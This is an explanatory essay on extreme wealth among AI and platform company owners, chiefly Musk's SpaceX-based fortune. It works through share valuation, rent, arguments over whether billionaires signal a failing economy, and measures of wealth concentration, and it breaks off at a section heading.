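# Extreme Wealth, the Owners of AI and Platform Companies, and the Claim of a Failing Economy

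## What is a billionaire's fortune made of?

A billionaire is a person whose net worth, the market value of what they own minus what they owe, is at least a billion dollars. Forbes counted 3,428 billionaires in its March 2026 list, with a combined net worth of $20.1 trillion. Most of the largest fortunes belong to founders and major shareholders of technology firms. Some of those firms build artificial intelligence (AI) or the hardware it runs on. Others are platform companies, whose services connect groups of users and become more valuable as more users join. Elon Musk became the first trillionaire on 12 June 2026. He is chief executive of the car maker Tesla and of SpaceX, which launches rockets, sells satellite internet and develops AI.

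Critics see such fortunes as evidence that the economic system works badly (the failure argument). Defenders reply that the fortunes reflect the value their owners created for other people, and are small compared with it (the value argument). Both sides measure the fortunes in dollars, but very little of this wealth is money. Most technology billionaires hold theirs mainly in company shares, whose price depends on what buyers expect of the company's future.

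### Wealth, income and gains on paper

Wealth is what a person has at a given moment. Income is what they receive over a period, including wages, interest and dividends. One can be far larger than the other. SpaceX paid Musk a salary of $54,080 in 2025, the same as in every year since 2019, according to its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On 5 October 2026 alone, his fortune rose by $65 billion, or about 1.2 million years of that salary, as reported in The Straits Times' *Musk is a trillionaire again as SpaceX claws back post-IPO slump* (2026). The increase came from a rise in the value of shares he already owned, not from any payment to him.

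Economists call such a gain unrealised because the owner has not sold the asset. The gain becomes realised when the owner sells, and most income taxes, including the American one, apply only then. Musk made about $200 million from the sale of two early companies, Zip2 and PayPal, as Condon recounts in *Elon Musk, the trillionaire* (2026). He put the cash from this realised gain into SpaceX and Tesla. Much of what he has gained since is unrealised, in stock he has never sold.

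Compilers of rich lists multiply the number of shares a person owns by the latest price. Forbes does this every five minutes for listed companies while the stock market is open and once a day for private ones, according to Databoks' *10 Richest People in the World December 2025, Elon Musk Ranks First* (2025). A private company has no quoted price, so someone has to estimate it, and estimates can differ widely. *Musk may already be a trillionaire* (Ma, 2026) compared two estimates of Musk's fortune in May 2026, three weeks before SpaceX listed. One was $1.1 trillion, using a calculation by the magazine Barron's from recent private trades. The other, from the Bloomberg Billionaires Index, was $722 billion. The difference was larger than the entire fortune of the second-richest person in the world.

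### What a share price measures

A share is a claim on part of a company's current and future profits. To price it, a buyer has to forecast those profits and then mark them down, because money that arrives later is worth less than money now and may never arrive. The discount rate sets the yearly markdown. At 8%, a dollar due in one year is worth 1/1.08, or 93 cents, today, and a dollar due in two years is worth 1/1.08², or 86 cents.

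Take a company that will earn $10 billion over the coming year, pays all its profit out to its owners, and whose profit then grows by 3% a year for ever. The first year's profit is worth 10/1.08 = $9.26 billion today. The second year's is worth 10.3/1.08² = $8.83 billion. Each later term is 1.03/1.08 times the one before it, so the endless series adds up to a finite sum, which a short formula gives (textbooks call it the Gordon growth model):

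$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{profit}}{\text{discount rate} - \text{growth}}$$

Here that is 10/(0.08 − 0.03), or $200 billion. If investors come to expect 5% growth instead, the value rises to 10/(0.08 − 0.05), or $333 billion. A founder with 30% of the shares is then $40 billion richer, even though the company still earns the same $10 billion this year.

Small changes have such large effects because most of the company's value comes from profits far in the future. At 3% growth, the first ten years of profit make up 38% of the value, and at 5% growth they make up 25%. The discount rate matters as much as the growth rate. If investors accept a 7% return instead of 8%, the value of the company with 3% growth rises from $200 billion to $250 billion.

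The formula breaks down if growth reaches the discount rate, because the value then becomes infinite. It also overstates the worth of a firm that must reinvest its profits to keep growing. Analysts therefore tend to forecast the near years one by one and use the formula only for the steady years after that.

### SpaceX at $135 and at $63

SpaceX has no current profit to put into the formula. By Ma's figures, it lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.7 billion. Yet its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public, priced them at $135 each. That valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to *SpaceX reveals its share price and record valuation* (Roytburg, 2026). At an 8% discount rate and 5% growth, a company would need to earn about $53 billion a year, starting now, to be worth that much, so buyers were paying for businesses that SpaceX had yet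 to build.

The size of Musk's stake depends on which shares are counted. SpaceX lists 6.42 billion under his name, including those in trusts that he runs. Of these, 1.30 billion are unvested. He can vote them, but he keeps them only if the company reaches a series of market values and meets an operational goal. For 1 billion of the unvested shares, the goal is a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars, and for the rest it is data centres in space with enormous computing capacity. Another 350 million are shares he has the option to buy at $8.39 each. Without the unvested shares and the options, his stake is about 4.77 billion shares.

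| What one counts | Shares | Stake in SpaceX | Value at $135 | Value at $63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares owned outright | 4.77 billion | 36% | $643 billion | $300 billion |
| The same plus options | 5.12 billion | 38% | $688 billion | $319 billion |
| The same plus unvested shares | 6.42 billion | 48% | $864 billion | $401 billion |

Press reports often put Musk's stake in SpaceX at 42%, as does South's *Elon Musk Just Became the World's First Trillionaire*. That figure comes from counting the options as Musk's and leaving the unvested shares out of the company's total. The 36% figure is the plainest answer to how much of SpaceX he owned at the listing.

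CBS News rounded the shares up to 4.8 billion and valued them at $648 billion, with a further $44.3 billion for the options. CBS News' *Elon Musk becomes the world's first trillionaire with SpaceX's IPO* puts his fortune before the offering at an estimated $813 billion, including about $500 billion for SpaceX. Replacing that $500 billion with the value at the offer price brought the total to $1.005 trillion before the stock had traded on an exchange. The margin was thin enough that, by South's reckoning, a share price below about $134 would have put him back under $1 trillion.

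The last column of the table uses a different price. Morningstar, an investment research firm that earned no fees from the offering, valued the company at $780 billion in *When Unicorns Fly* and each share at $63. Morningstar's *Why We Think the SpaceX IPO Is Overvalued* attributes about $40 of the share value to the rocket and satellite businesses, about $6 to cash (mostly from the offering itself) less debt, and the remaining $16.50 to the AI business, mainly a plan to run data centres in orbit.

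Morningstar's analysts considered three scenarios for that plan. In the best, which they gave a 7% chance, orbital data centres succeed on a vast scale and add $108 a share. In the middle one, with a 50% chance, the centres work within limits and add $23.50. In the worst, with a 43% chance, they fail and the wasted investment subtracts $6.20. The average, weighted by probability, is between $16 and $17. The analysts found that justifying $135 would require a 77% chance of the best scenario, a 23% chance of the middle one, and no chance of failure.

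So the same model of the company can produce both the offer price and Morningstar's price, depending on the odds used for a technology that nobody has yet made work. At $63 a share, Musk's 4.77 billion shares are worth $300 billion. (Scaling down the $648 billion by Morningstar's value for the whole company gives $286 billion.) Well over $300 billion of his wealth on listing day therefore depended on those odds.

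Morningstar may be too pessimistic, and investors did not adopt its figure, but their own valuations changed sharply. According to the Bloomberg figures in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026), Musk's fortune reached $1.32 trillion on 16 June, fell to $957 billion by 24 June and to $683.6 billion at the start of August, and was back at $1.04 trillion on 5 October. Tesla stock made up $156.6 billion of the October total, and his tunnelling and brain-implant companies less than $17 billion together. Nearly all the rest was SpaceX. These swings make the fortune an awkward measure of value created, or of value taken from others, and anyone who uses it that way has to give the date.

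### What paper wealth can and cannot do

Musk could not turn his SpaceX shares into $643 billion of cash. A quoted price is the price of the latest trade, which involves only a small number of shares. Even SpaceX's record $75 billion offering put at most 4.9% of the company's shares on sale, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX Launches History's Largest IPO*. Musk holds more than eight times the number of shares that SpaceX sold that day. To sell them all, he would have to find less and less enthusiastic buyers, and the founder's exit would lower everyone's expectations for the company. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that large sales, or even the expectation of them, could push the price down. Securities rules also limit how fast insiders can sell.

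The wealth is still real. An owner can sell gradually over years at close to the market price. Even a sale at half the offer price would bring in more than $300 billion.

Borrowing is the other way to get cash. The owner pledges shares to a lender as security, receives a loan, and keeps both the shares and any later rise in their price. A loan is not income, so the owner owes no income tax on it. *Elon Musk Becomes World's First Trillionaire After Historic SpaceX IPO* (Curry, 2026) points out that Musk can raise billions this way for acquisitions or investments. If the share price falls, the lender may demand more security or sell the pledged shares. Pledging can also reduce Musk's voting power at SpaceX, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and, with some exceptions, become one-vote shares if he sells or pledges them. Before the listing, he had pledged only 237,530 of his SpaceX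 shares, worth about $32 million at the offer price.

Those votes are part of what the fortune gives its owner. Musk came out of the offering with 82.4% of the votes in SpaceX but a much smaller share of its value. An owner can use wealth to control a firm without finding a buyer or a lender, but the control lasts only until the owner cashes out.

Swings in share prices also affect inequality statistics. The usual measure is the top wealth share, which is the percentage of all household wealth held by a top group, such as the richest 0.1%. Imagine a country with $100 billion of household wealth, of which the top group has $20 billion, all in shares. Its top wealth share is 20%. If those shares double in price and nothing else changes, the group has $40 billion out of $120 billion, and the top wealth share rises to 33%. No money has moved to the group from the rest of the population, but the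 group now has a larger claim on whatever the country produces later, provided the forecasts behind the share price come true.

### Profit above the normal return

The valuation formula also helps explain why some companies create fortunes and others don't. Suppose investors put $50 billion into a company, and they could earn 8% a year on other investments of similar risk. A profit of $4 billion a year would just compensate them for their capital and its risk. Economists call this the normal return. With no growth, the company is worth $4 billion / 0.08 = $50 billion, which is what it cost to build, so its owners have a decent investment but haven't become rich from it.

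If the same company earns $10 billion a year, it is worth 10/0.08 = $125 billion. The extra $75 billion is today's value of the $6 billion a year above the normal return. When a founder starts with little and ends up with a huge fortune in shares, most of that fortune is a claim on extra profit that the company earns or that investors hope it will earn.

The extra profit can come from innovation. SpaceX worked out how to land and reuse its boosters, which cut the cost of a launch below what its rivals could manage. Extra profit from innovation is called Schumpeterian profit, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, and it shrinks as competitors catch up. Extra profit can also come from market power, which is a firm's ability to keep its price above cost without losing its customers to rivals. The two sources are hard to separate. Ma notes that SpaceX is a top launch provider for both NASA and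 the Pentagon, and a firm can reach such a position through better engineering and then use it to keep prices high.

Another concept, economic rent, applies to both. It is income above what was needed to bring a resource or an effort into use. The textbook case is a field that gains value because the city builds a railway station next to it. The owner did nothing, and the land would have been there anyway, so the whole increase is rent. With a new technology, how much of the profit looks like rent depends on whether one judges it before or after the technology succeeds. Once a rocket flies, keeping it flying takes much less money than its owners earn from it, and the difference looks like rent. Before it flew, investors faced a good chance of losing everything. If ten ventures cost $1 billion each and only one succeeds, that one has to be worth at least $10 billion for the investors as a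 group to get their money back. The winner's profit up to that point, plus a normal return for the wait and the risk, is a cost of having the technology at all. Any profit above that is rent, and the failure argument and the value argument differ on how much of today's fortunes it makes up.

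## What is the argument that extreme wealth signals a failing economy?

People who argue that extreme wealth signals a failing economy believe that a large part of the biggest fortunes is rent that a better-run economy would not have produced. A January 2018 report by the anti-poverty charity Oxfam counted 2,043 billionaires, with a new one every two days, and estimated that the richest 1% had received 82% of the past year's growth in global wealth. Jim Clarken, the head of Oxfam Ireland, called the boom in billionaires "a symptom of a failing economic system" in the branch's *Oxfam reports biggest ever global increase in billionaires* (2018).

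The three reasons Oxfam gave were that workers had lost rights, companies were cutting costs relentlessly to pay shareholders more, and big business had too much influence over government policy. Oxfam America's *Oxfam analysis shows new billionaire was created every other day* adds that rewards for inherited wealth were rising too. Low pay can quickly increase owners' fortunes because investors value a company at a multiple of its yearly profit. If they pay 15 times profit, a company that cuts its wage bill by $100 million a year becomes about $1.5 billion more valuable, ignoring tax. In Oxfam's own example, raising all 2.5 million Vietnamese garment workers to a living wage would cost $2.2 billion a year, about a third of what the top five companies in the garment sector paid their shareholders in 2016.

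A year later Dan Riffle, policy adviser to the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, turned the idea into a slogan by changing his Twitter name to "Every Billionaire Is a Policy Failure", as Reason's *Should Paul McCartney and Other Billionaires Be 'Abolished'?* recounts. The slogan came back in 2025, when Zohran Mamdani, now mayor of New York, said during his campaign that there shouldn't be billionaires. Patriotic Millionaires, a group of rich Americans who want higher taxes on the rich, took up the phrase in *To billionaire or not to billionaire, that is the question*. The group blames politicians for letting the minimum wage stagnate, failing to protect unions and allowing monopolies to form.

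Ocasio-Cortez went further in May 2026, saying on a podcast that "you can't earn a billion dollars," Fox News reported. In her view, people reach that sum through market power, broken rules or underpaid labour. Marquis (2026) returned to Oxfam's metaphor in *Billionaires Are the Symptom, Not the Disease* and named corporate power as the disease. Some of the firms behind the newest fortunes share part of this worry. OpenAI warned in an April 2026 policy paper that AI could further concentrate wealth and power, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026).

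### The argument in four premises

The slogan leaves out most of the reasoning. A fuller version, and the hardest to dismiss, goes like this:

1. In a competitive market, rivals wear away profits above the normal return.
2. A fortune of billions therefore needs a barrier to competition, an inheritance, political favour or luck.
3. A well-designed economic system would limit all of these.
4. Fortunes of billions persist, so the system we have does not limit them.

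The same reasoning applies to Oxfam's point about labour. In a competitive labour market, an employer who underpays loses staff to employers who pay more, so underpayment can last only if some barrier prevents this.

Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, offered a harsher second premise in 2019. By his account, anyone with a billion dollars exploited a monopoly, traded on inside information, bribed politicians, or inherited from someone who did. His list doesn't include luck, so it attributes every billion-dollar fortune to wrongdoing. The group Patriotic Millionaires instead describes many billionaires as honest people who were "extremely lucky winners of an extremely rigged system". This claim is easier to defend because an example of an honest billionaire wouldn't disprove it.

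### A dollar from each of 200 million customers

The first premise is textbook economics, but it doesn't specify how quickly rivals catch up, and an innovator can earn a lot before they do. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, gives an example in which the average American household buys one unit a week of a product that costs $1.80 to make and sells for $2. An innovator learns to make it for $1.50, charges $1.90 and wins half the market, or 3.48 billion units a year. At a profit of 40 cents each, the innovator makes $1.39 billion in the year before competitors copy the method. The price then drops to $1.70, and the margin returns to 20 cents a unit.

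That sum somewhat overstates the profit from the innovation. If 20 cents a unit is the normal return on the factories and stock that production requires, only the other 20 cents is extra profit, which comes to about $700 million. The innovator would need a lead of about 17 months to make a billion dollars from the innovation. But 17 months is not a long time, so the example still works.

Scale can also produce a billionaire from a tiny profit per customer. A company that makes a profit of $1 a year from each of 200 million people earns $200 million a year. At 15 times earnings, the company is worth $3 billion, and a founder who owns a third of it is a billionaire. A multiple of 15 is ordinary, since the valuation formula gives it for a discount rate of 8% and growth of 1.3%.

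Paul Graham, co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, reaches a similar conclusion from growth rates. In *How to Earn a Billion Dollars*, Graham (2026) calculates that revenue growing by 15% a month multiplies about 4,384 times in five years, from $10,000 a month to about $44 million. He argues that a founder can achieve such growth by pleasing customers, and that cheating cannot make the market bigger.

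These examples refute the claim that nobody can make a billion dollars without mistreating someone, but they don't explain why rivals stay away. Suppose the company with 200 million customers needed $500 million of capital. A normal 8% return on that is $40 million a year, which leaves $160 million of extra profit. If rivals eliminate the extra profit after five years, it is worth only about $640 million today. With the capital added, the company is worth $1.14 billion instead of $3 billion, and the founder's third is worth $380 million. Even if the extra profit lasted forever without growing, the company would be worth $2.5 billion. Buyers who pay $3 billion are counting on competitors to fail for a very long time. Graham is right that cheating can't enlarge a market, but a firm can keep more of the market for longer if it buys or blocks its rivals.

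A large enough market can make up for a short lead. With 600 million customers, and capital and profit three times as large, the founder's one-third stake is worth $1.14 billion even if rivals catch up in five years. The second premise is therefore false, and critics need to add "a temporary lead in a very large market" to the list. This addition gives an innocent explanation for the wealth of many ordinary billionaires, but it explains the largest fortunes less well. On the same assumptions, a $300 billion stake would require a company that earns about $158 billion a year.

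### Would a well-designed system limit them?

Governments create some barriers to competition on purpose. The singer Taylor Swift has an estimated $2 billion from tickets, merchandise and music that she owns. Noahpinion's *Do billionaires earn their money?* points out that Ocasio-Cortez is technically right about Swift, because copyright is a government-granted monopoly. Yet few people would say that writers and musicians don't earn their income. Patents similarly let inventors keep rivals out for a time so that inventing pays.

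Reason's *You Don't Have To Be a Billionaire To Be a Leech* (2026) defends such fortunes with an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If all wealth were divided equally and people could then pay to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, he would soon have far more than anyone else, and everyone who paid him would have done so willingly. On this view, a fortune should be judged by how it was acquired, not by its size. But the article concedes that many libertarians consider copyright an unjust privilege. If they are right, part of Swift's wealth fails this test.

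In National Memo's *No, We Don't Need Billionaires* (2026), the economist Dean Baker calls it "largely tautological" to credit the very rich with spreading important technologies, as their defenders do. The rules let people get super-rich by controlling a technology, so the people who spread it are naturally super-rich. The polio vaccine, which reached most of the world without a mega-rich owner, is one good counterexample, though a vaccine with public backing may be a poor guide to rockets or online shops.

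The two sides disagree much less about political favours. The Hoover essay defends Musk but acknowledges that Tesla gained greatly from a federal rule that made other carmakers pay firms producing electric vehicles. No system can abolish luck. A government can only tax the winners, and if it taxes them too heavily, fewer people will back risky ventures. The third premise is therefore strong when wealth comes from political favours or from monopolies that serve no purpose, but weak when it comes from barriers that make something useful possible.

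The fourth premise needs better evidence than a count of billionaires. The number on Forbes' list rose by about two-thirds between 2017 and 2026, but it could rise even while competition destroys old fortunes, if new firms create more of them. The threshold also stays at a billion dollars as prices and economies grow. If every fortune grew by 5% a year, in step with the economy, a person with $645 million in 2017 would be a billionaire in 2026 without any change in how the country divides its wealth. Critics who say the system fails to limit extra profits have to show how long particular firms keep them.

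### Michael Strain's defence

Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The War on Billionaires Is Dangerous Nonsense* (2026) that billionaires created new wealth and kept a small share of it. He accuses Ocasio-Cortez of treating the economy as a zero-sum game, in which one person's income can rise only if another's falls.

Strain relies on an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the benefits of new technology between 1948 and 2001. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had $273 billion when Strain wrote. Strain reasons that if this was about 2.2% of the value Bezos created, the rest of society gained $12.7 trillion, through cheaper goods and fewer trips to the shops. He concludes that nobody has rigged the economy and that Americans "receive their just rewards".

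The calculation is seriously flawed because it treats every change in a fortune caused by share prices as a change in public benefit about 45 times as large. Musk's fortune fell by almost half in about seven weeks in the summer of 2026. By Strain's method, the value Musk had created for everyone else shrank by $28 trillion in that time. When Strain (2019) first made such estimates, in *Thankful for Billionaire Innovators*, he did warn that they were "very back-of-the-envelope" and that net worth has many causes.

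Nordhaus estimated an average for innovation, so applying his figure to a fortune also assumes that the fortune came from innovation, which is what the two sides dispute. If Bezos became $1 billion richer because Amazon overcharged its customers, the same calculation would show a benefit to society of more than $44 billion.

A subtler reply is to ask what would have happened without the founder. Astral Codex Ten's *Billionaires, Surplus, And Replaceability* supposes that if Bezos had never lived, someone else would have built a similar company two years later. He would then deserve credit for only two years of Amazon. At a discount rate of 8%, getting a steady yearly benefit two years earlier is worth 1 − 1/1.08², or 14%, of the whole stream. That share of Strain's $12.7 trillion is $1.8 trillion, still more than six times Bezos's fortune. But the blog's example puts Amazon's total value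 at $1 trillion and Bezos's part at $250 billion, so two years' credit is about $140 billion, less than he received. Whether Bezos received more than he contributed therefore depends on Amazon's total value, which neither writer has measured, and on the length of the delay, which nobody can observe. The post also questions whether anyone else would have started SpaceX.

Critics also ask who would have received the money if several such companies had competed. The companies would probably have cut prices, leaving customers with more of the benefit. Much of the deadlock arises because Strain compares the world with Amazon to a world without it, while critics compare it to a world where Amazon has strong rivals. Customers could have gained far more from Amazon than Bezos did, even if he gained far more than he would have in a competitive market.

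### Three claims behind one slogan

According to the premises above, the fortunes were caused by something that policy should have prevented, but many people who repeat the slogan mean something else.

In January 2019 Ocasio-Cortez said it was wrong for a system to allow billionaires while people in parts of Alabama still got ringworm for lack of public health care. This is a claim about coexistence. It doesn't depend on where the money came from, because the poverty would be just as avoidable if every billionaire had earned every dollar. Patriotic Millionaires argue in the same way when they set 902 American billionaires beside 37 million people in poverty. Dean (2025), in *Is every billionaire a policy failure?*, connects the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who accepted inequality only if it benefits the worst-off. A reply on the economics website Econlib objected that Ocasio-Cortez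 seemed to assume a strong link between the fortunes and the disease. Her claim can do without that link, but then the failure lies in the neglect of the poor, and a government could end it with taxes on a much wider group than billionaires. (Whether there is a moral limit to wealth is a further matter.)

Other critics object to the effects of these fortunes. In *Should Billionaires Exist?*, Hanauer and Volsky argue that extreme wealth buys political power, distorts housing and health care, and makes societies sicker. Ritz, debating them, agrees about political influence but disputes much of the rest. He notes that West Virginia, one of only three US states without a billionaire, has the country's highest rate of "deaths of despair" (from suicide or addiction). That counts against blaming a state's misery on its own billionaires, but a single case can't settle whether inequality damages health.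 Hanauer and Volsky cite research that links inequality to infant deaths and murder.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Competition policy addresses bad causes of extreme wealth, such as monopoly, but it would do little for a poor family in Alabama next year. A wealth tax might weaken billionaires' political influence but leave in place the monopolies that enriched them. Evidence for one claim also doesn't establish the others, since an honestly earned fortune can still fund an election campaign.

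### What would make a fortune a signal?

A symptom is useful to a doctor only if sick people have it more often than healthy people do. In the same way, billion-dollar fortunes signal a failing economy only if they are likelier in a failing economy than in a sound one. Probability theory gives the exact rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{failing} \mid \text{fortunes})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{fortunes})} = \frac{P(\text{failing})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{fortunes} \mid \text{failing})}{P(\text{fortunes} \mid \text{sound})}$$

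In an invented example, 100 of 200 countries have failing economies and 100 have sound ones. Billionaires live in 90 of the countries with failing economies and 60 of those with sound ones. A country picked at random has a 50% chance of having a failing economy. If it has billionaires, the chance is only ten percentage points higher, at 60%, because 90 of the 150 countries with billionaires have failing economies. If billionaires were equally common in both groups, their presence wouldn't change the estimate, and if they were more common in sound economies, their presence would be a good sign.

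Some defenders of billionaires see extreme wealth as a sign of a healthy economy. *In Defense of Billionaires* (Lowry, 2026) calls entrepreneurial billionaires "an indicator of the vitality of an economy" and points out that the United States has more of them than the more populous European Union and has grown faster. *While Democrats Wage War on the Wealthy* (Curtis, 2026) claims that countries with more billionaires per head have less poverty. *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Has A Serious Billionaire Problem* (Issues & Insights, 2019) observes that Sweden and Norway, which Ocasio-Cortez has held up as models, also have billionaires.

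These comparisons show that billionaires are common in places that most people would call successful, so their mere presence is weak evidence of failure. They don't show that billionaires make a country prosperous, because rich countries have more valuable companies and therefore more people who own large pieces of them. Many billionaires also became rich under the same laws and in the same stock market boom, so each one isn't a separate piece of evidence, despite the word "every" in the slogan.

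The answer also depends on how the economy is judged. Lowry looks at growth and technology, while Oxfam looks at wages and who receives the gains. A country can do well by Lowry's measures and badly by Oxfam's, in which case its billionaires could be a sign of both success and failure.

More specific facts make better signals. In another invented example, if most billionaire wealth came from monopoly and political connections in 60% of failing economies but only 10% of sound ones, finding that pattern would raise the probability that an economy is failing from 50% to 86%. Oxfam's more recent estimate that about 60% of billionaire wealth comes from inheritance, cronyism, corruption or monopoly power is this stronger kind of evidence, if the estimate is reliable.

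## How concentrated is wealth, and how much of the recent rise comes from AI?

A count of billionaires is also a weak signal because the organizations that publish these counts disagree. Forbes, the Swiss bank UBS, and Altrata, a firm that sells data on rich people, each publish their own worldwide count.

| Compiler | Date of the valuation | Billionaires | Combined net worth | Average fortune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
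| Forbes | 1 March 2026 | 3,428 | $20.1 trillion | $5.9 billion |
| UBS | Probably spring 2026 | 3,302 | $19.7 trillion | $6.0 billion |
| Altrata | 2025 | 3,795 | $15.1 trillion | $4.0 billion |

Forbes used share prices and exchange rates from 1 March, according to IBTimes UK's *2026's Richest Billionaires Revealed* (2026). UBS (2026) released its figures on 3 December, but Bloomberg's *The World Now Has 3,302 Billionaires and They’re Getting Richer* (2026) gave the same count on 30 June, so the count dates from then or earlier. UBS's *Billionaire Ambitions Report 2025* (2025) used data up to 4 April. If UBS used the same cutoff date in 2026, its $19.7 trillion figure predates the SpaceX listing in June. The Altrata count comes from Imberg and Shaban's *Billionaire Census 2026* (2026).

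Differences in method must account for much of why Altrata finds more billionaires but about $5 trillion less wealth. Dates alone can't explain the gap, because Forbes' total for 2025 was already $16.1 trillion, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List*, and UBS's was $15.8 trillion that April. One choice is whether to count relatives separately. Five relatives with $2 billion each can appear as five billionaires or as one person "and family" with $10 billion. Another is how to value private companies. Counting relatives separately raises the headcount and cautious valuations lower the total, so Altrata's result probably reflects some of both. UBS and Forbes agree more closely, but UBS covers only 47 markets and takes some data from Forbes, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

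### A line that stays at $1 billion

Altrata's count of billionaires rose 58%, from 2,397 in 2016 to 3,795 in 2025. How much of that rise comes from the fixed $1 billion threshold depends on how many people are just above it. Altrata puts 1,753 people, 46% of the 2025 total, between $1 billion and $2 billion.

Large fortunes roughly follow a power law, in which the number of people above a given level falls by a constant proportion each time the level doubles. With wealth $w$ in billions of dollars:

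$$N(w) = N(1) \times w^{-a}$$

Altrata counts 3,795 people worth more than $1 billion and 2,042 worth more than $2 billion, which gives a Pareto exponent $a$ of about 0.89. The world economy grew by about half in dollar terms between 2016 and 2025, so a $1 billion threshold that grew at the same rate would now be about $1.5 billion. About 3,795 × 1.5^−0.89, or 2,650 people, would be above it. That is 10% more than the number of billionaires in 2016, compared with a 58% rise when the threshold stays at $1 billion.

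The growing number of billionaires that critics cite therefore mostly reflects the growth of the economy. But billionaires' total wealth grew much faster than the economy over the same nine years, doubling from $7.4 trillion to $15.1 trillion, according to Altrata.

### Twenty-nine people

Much of that extra money belongs to very few people. In 2025, 29 people had more than $50 billion each. Together they held $4.1 trillion, or 27.2% of all billionaire wealth, up from a 7.2% share in 2017.

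The comparison is imperfect because the 7.2% in 2017 belonged to the ten people then worth more than $50 billion, and more people have since crossed that fixed line. Comparing ten people with ten is fairer. The 29 have $141 billion each on average, so the richest ten of them must have at least $1.4 trillion together, which is over 9% of the total. Their true share is surely much higher, because the largest fortunes are far above that average. On Forbes' March 2026 list, Elon Musk ($839 billion) and the Google founders Larry Page ($257 billion) and Sergey Brin ($237 billion) held 6.6% of all billionaire wealth, nearly the share that ten people held in 2017.

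Among billionaires with less than $50 billion, the average fortune fell from $3.1 billion in 2017 to $2.9 billion in 2025, partly because the most successful members of the group passed $50 billion and left it. The group's combined wealth rose from $8.5 trillion to $11.0 trillion, but its membership grew faster, from 2,744 to 3,766. UBS's *Billionaire Ambitions Report 2026* (2026) complains in its executive summary that the public looks at a handful of billionaires who are "hardly representative" of the rest. Those few are indeed unrepresentative, but they now hold over a quarter of all billionaire wealth.

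### Shares of all household wealth

The usual source on how wealth is divided among U.S. households is the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, since lists of billionaires leave out everyone else. Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, reports that the top 1% share is the highest since the series began in 1989. The bottom half of households holds 2.3%.

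The top 0.1% of households had about $28 trillion in wealth at the end of June 2026, or 15% of the national total of nearly $186 trillion. *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* (Ensign and Lahart, 2026) puts the average household in this group at more than $200 million. The group's wealth has more than doubled since the end of 2019. The rest of the top 1% had a smaller gain of 68%, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

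Stocks and mutual funds accounted for about $10 trillion of the top 0.1%'s $14.5 trillion gain. The bottom half of the country owns about $4 trillion in total. Yet Ensign and Lahart point out that the bottom half gained more than any other group in percentage terms, thanks to rising house prices and pandemic relief payments. The poor in the United States did not get poorer in these years, but they started with so little that even very fast growth added little to their share of the country's wealth.

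The Fed builds these figures from quarterly accounts and a survey carried out every three years, according to the notes to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026). The accounts give the total of each asset that households own, and the survey shows which households own it. The most detailed survey data are from 2022, so the Fed must estimate how ownership has shifted since then. The survey leaves out the 400 richest Americans to protect their privacy. The Fed adds them from Forbes' list, so any error in Forbes' valuations carries over into the official shares.

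The *World Inequality Report 2026*, from the World Inequality Lab, estimates that the top 10% of adults worldwide own three-quarters of all personal wealth, the top 1% own 37%, and the poorer half own 2%. The top 0.001%, about 56,000 people, own about 6%, up from almost 4% in 1995. *What the world learned from the American century* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this group owns more than the poorest 4 billion people combined. These global estimates are less reliable than the American ones because many countries lack good wealth surveys or tax data.

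Lichtenberg also cites a UBS study of ordinary households, which found that the share of adults in the world with less than $10,000 fell from nearly 75% in 2000 to just over 41%. In 2025, however, median wealth (that of the person in the middle) fell in most of the 56 markets UBS tracks, even as the average rose. Average wealth per adult in the United States is $696,277, about ten times the median of $68,998. A gap this large arises when a few very large fortunes pull up the average.

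### Working out wealth from tax returns

Most countries, including the United States, don't tax wealth every year, so their tax offices don't record it. They do record income from wealth, such as interest and dividends, and economists can work backwards from that. In *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913* (2016), Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman divided the total value of each kind of asset by the total income it produced, then multiplied each taxpayer's income by the result:

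$$\text{wealth} = \sum_{\text{assets}} \text{income from asset} \times \frac{\text{all households' holdings of asset}}{\text{all households' income from asset}}$$

Suppose American households hold $10 trillion in bonds and deposits and report $100 billion of interest. The average return is 1%, so a taxpayer who reports $1 million of interest appears to own $100 million of these assets. Saez and Zucman used this method and found that the top 0.1%'s share of wealth rose from 7% in 1978 to 22% in 2012.

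The method's weak point is its assumption that everyone earns the same return on the same kind of asset. Ordinary households keep much of their money in bank deposits, which paid almost nothing after the 2008 financial crisis. Rich households own more corporate bonds and private loans, which paid several percent. If the taxpayer in the example earned 4%, the $1 million of interest came from $25 million, and the method's estimate of $100 million is four times too high.

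Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick allowed for such differences in *Top Wealth in America* (2023) by assigning higher interest rates to richer people and valuing private businesses industry by industry. They found that the top 0.1% share rose from 7% in 1978 to 14% in 2016, about half the increase in the earlier estimates. Saez and Zucman have since changed their treatment of interest, which brought the two sets of estimates closer. Both teams found that the top share at least doubled, but they disagree about whether it rose more than that.

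Neither method suits the founders of technology companies. An owner who receives no dividends and sells no shares reports no income from them, so multiplying reported income to estimate wealth values those shares at zero. Economists correct for this with data on realised gains and with rich lists, so they again rely on Forbes. The 14% for 2016 and the Fed's 15% for 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the Fed includes cars and promised pensions in household wealth. These make up more of ordinary families' wealth, which lowers the Fed's top shares. The two figures therefore don't show that concentration has barely changed in ten years.

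### The quarrel over top incomes

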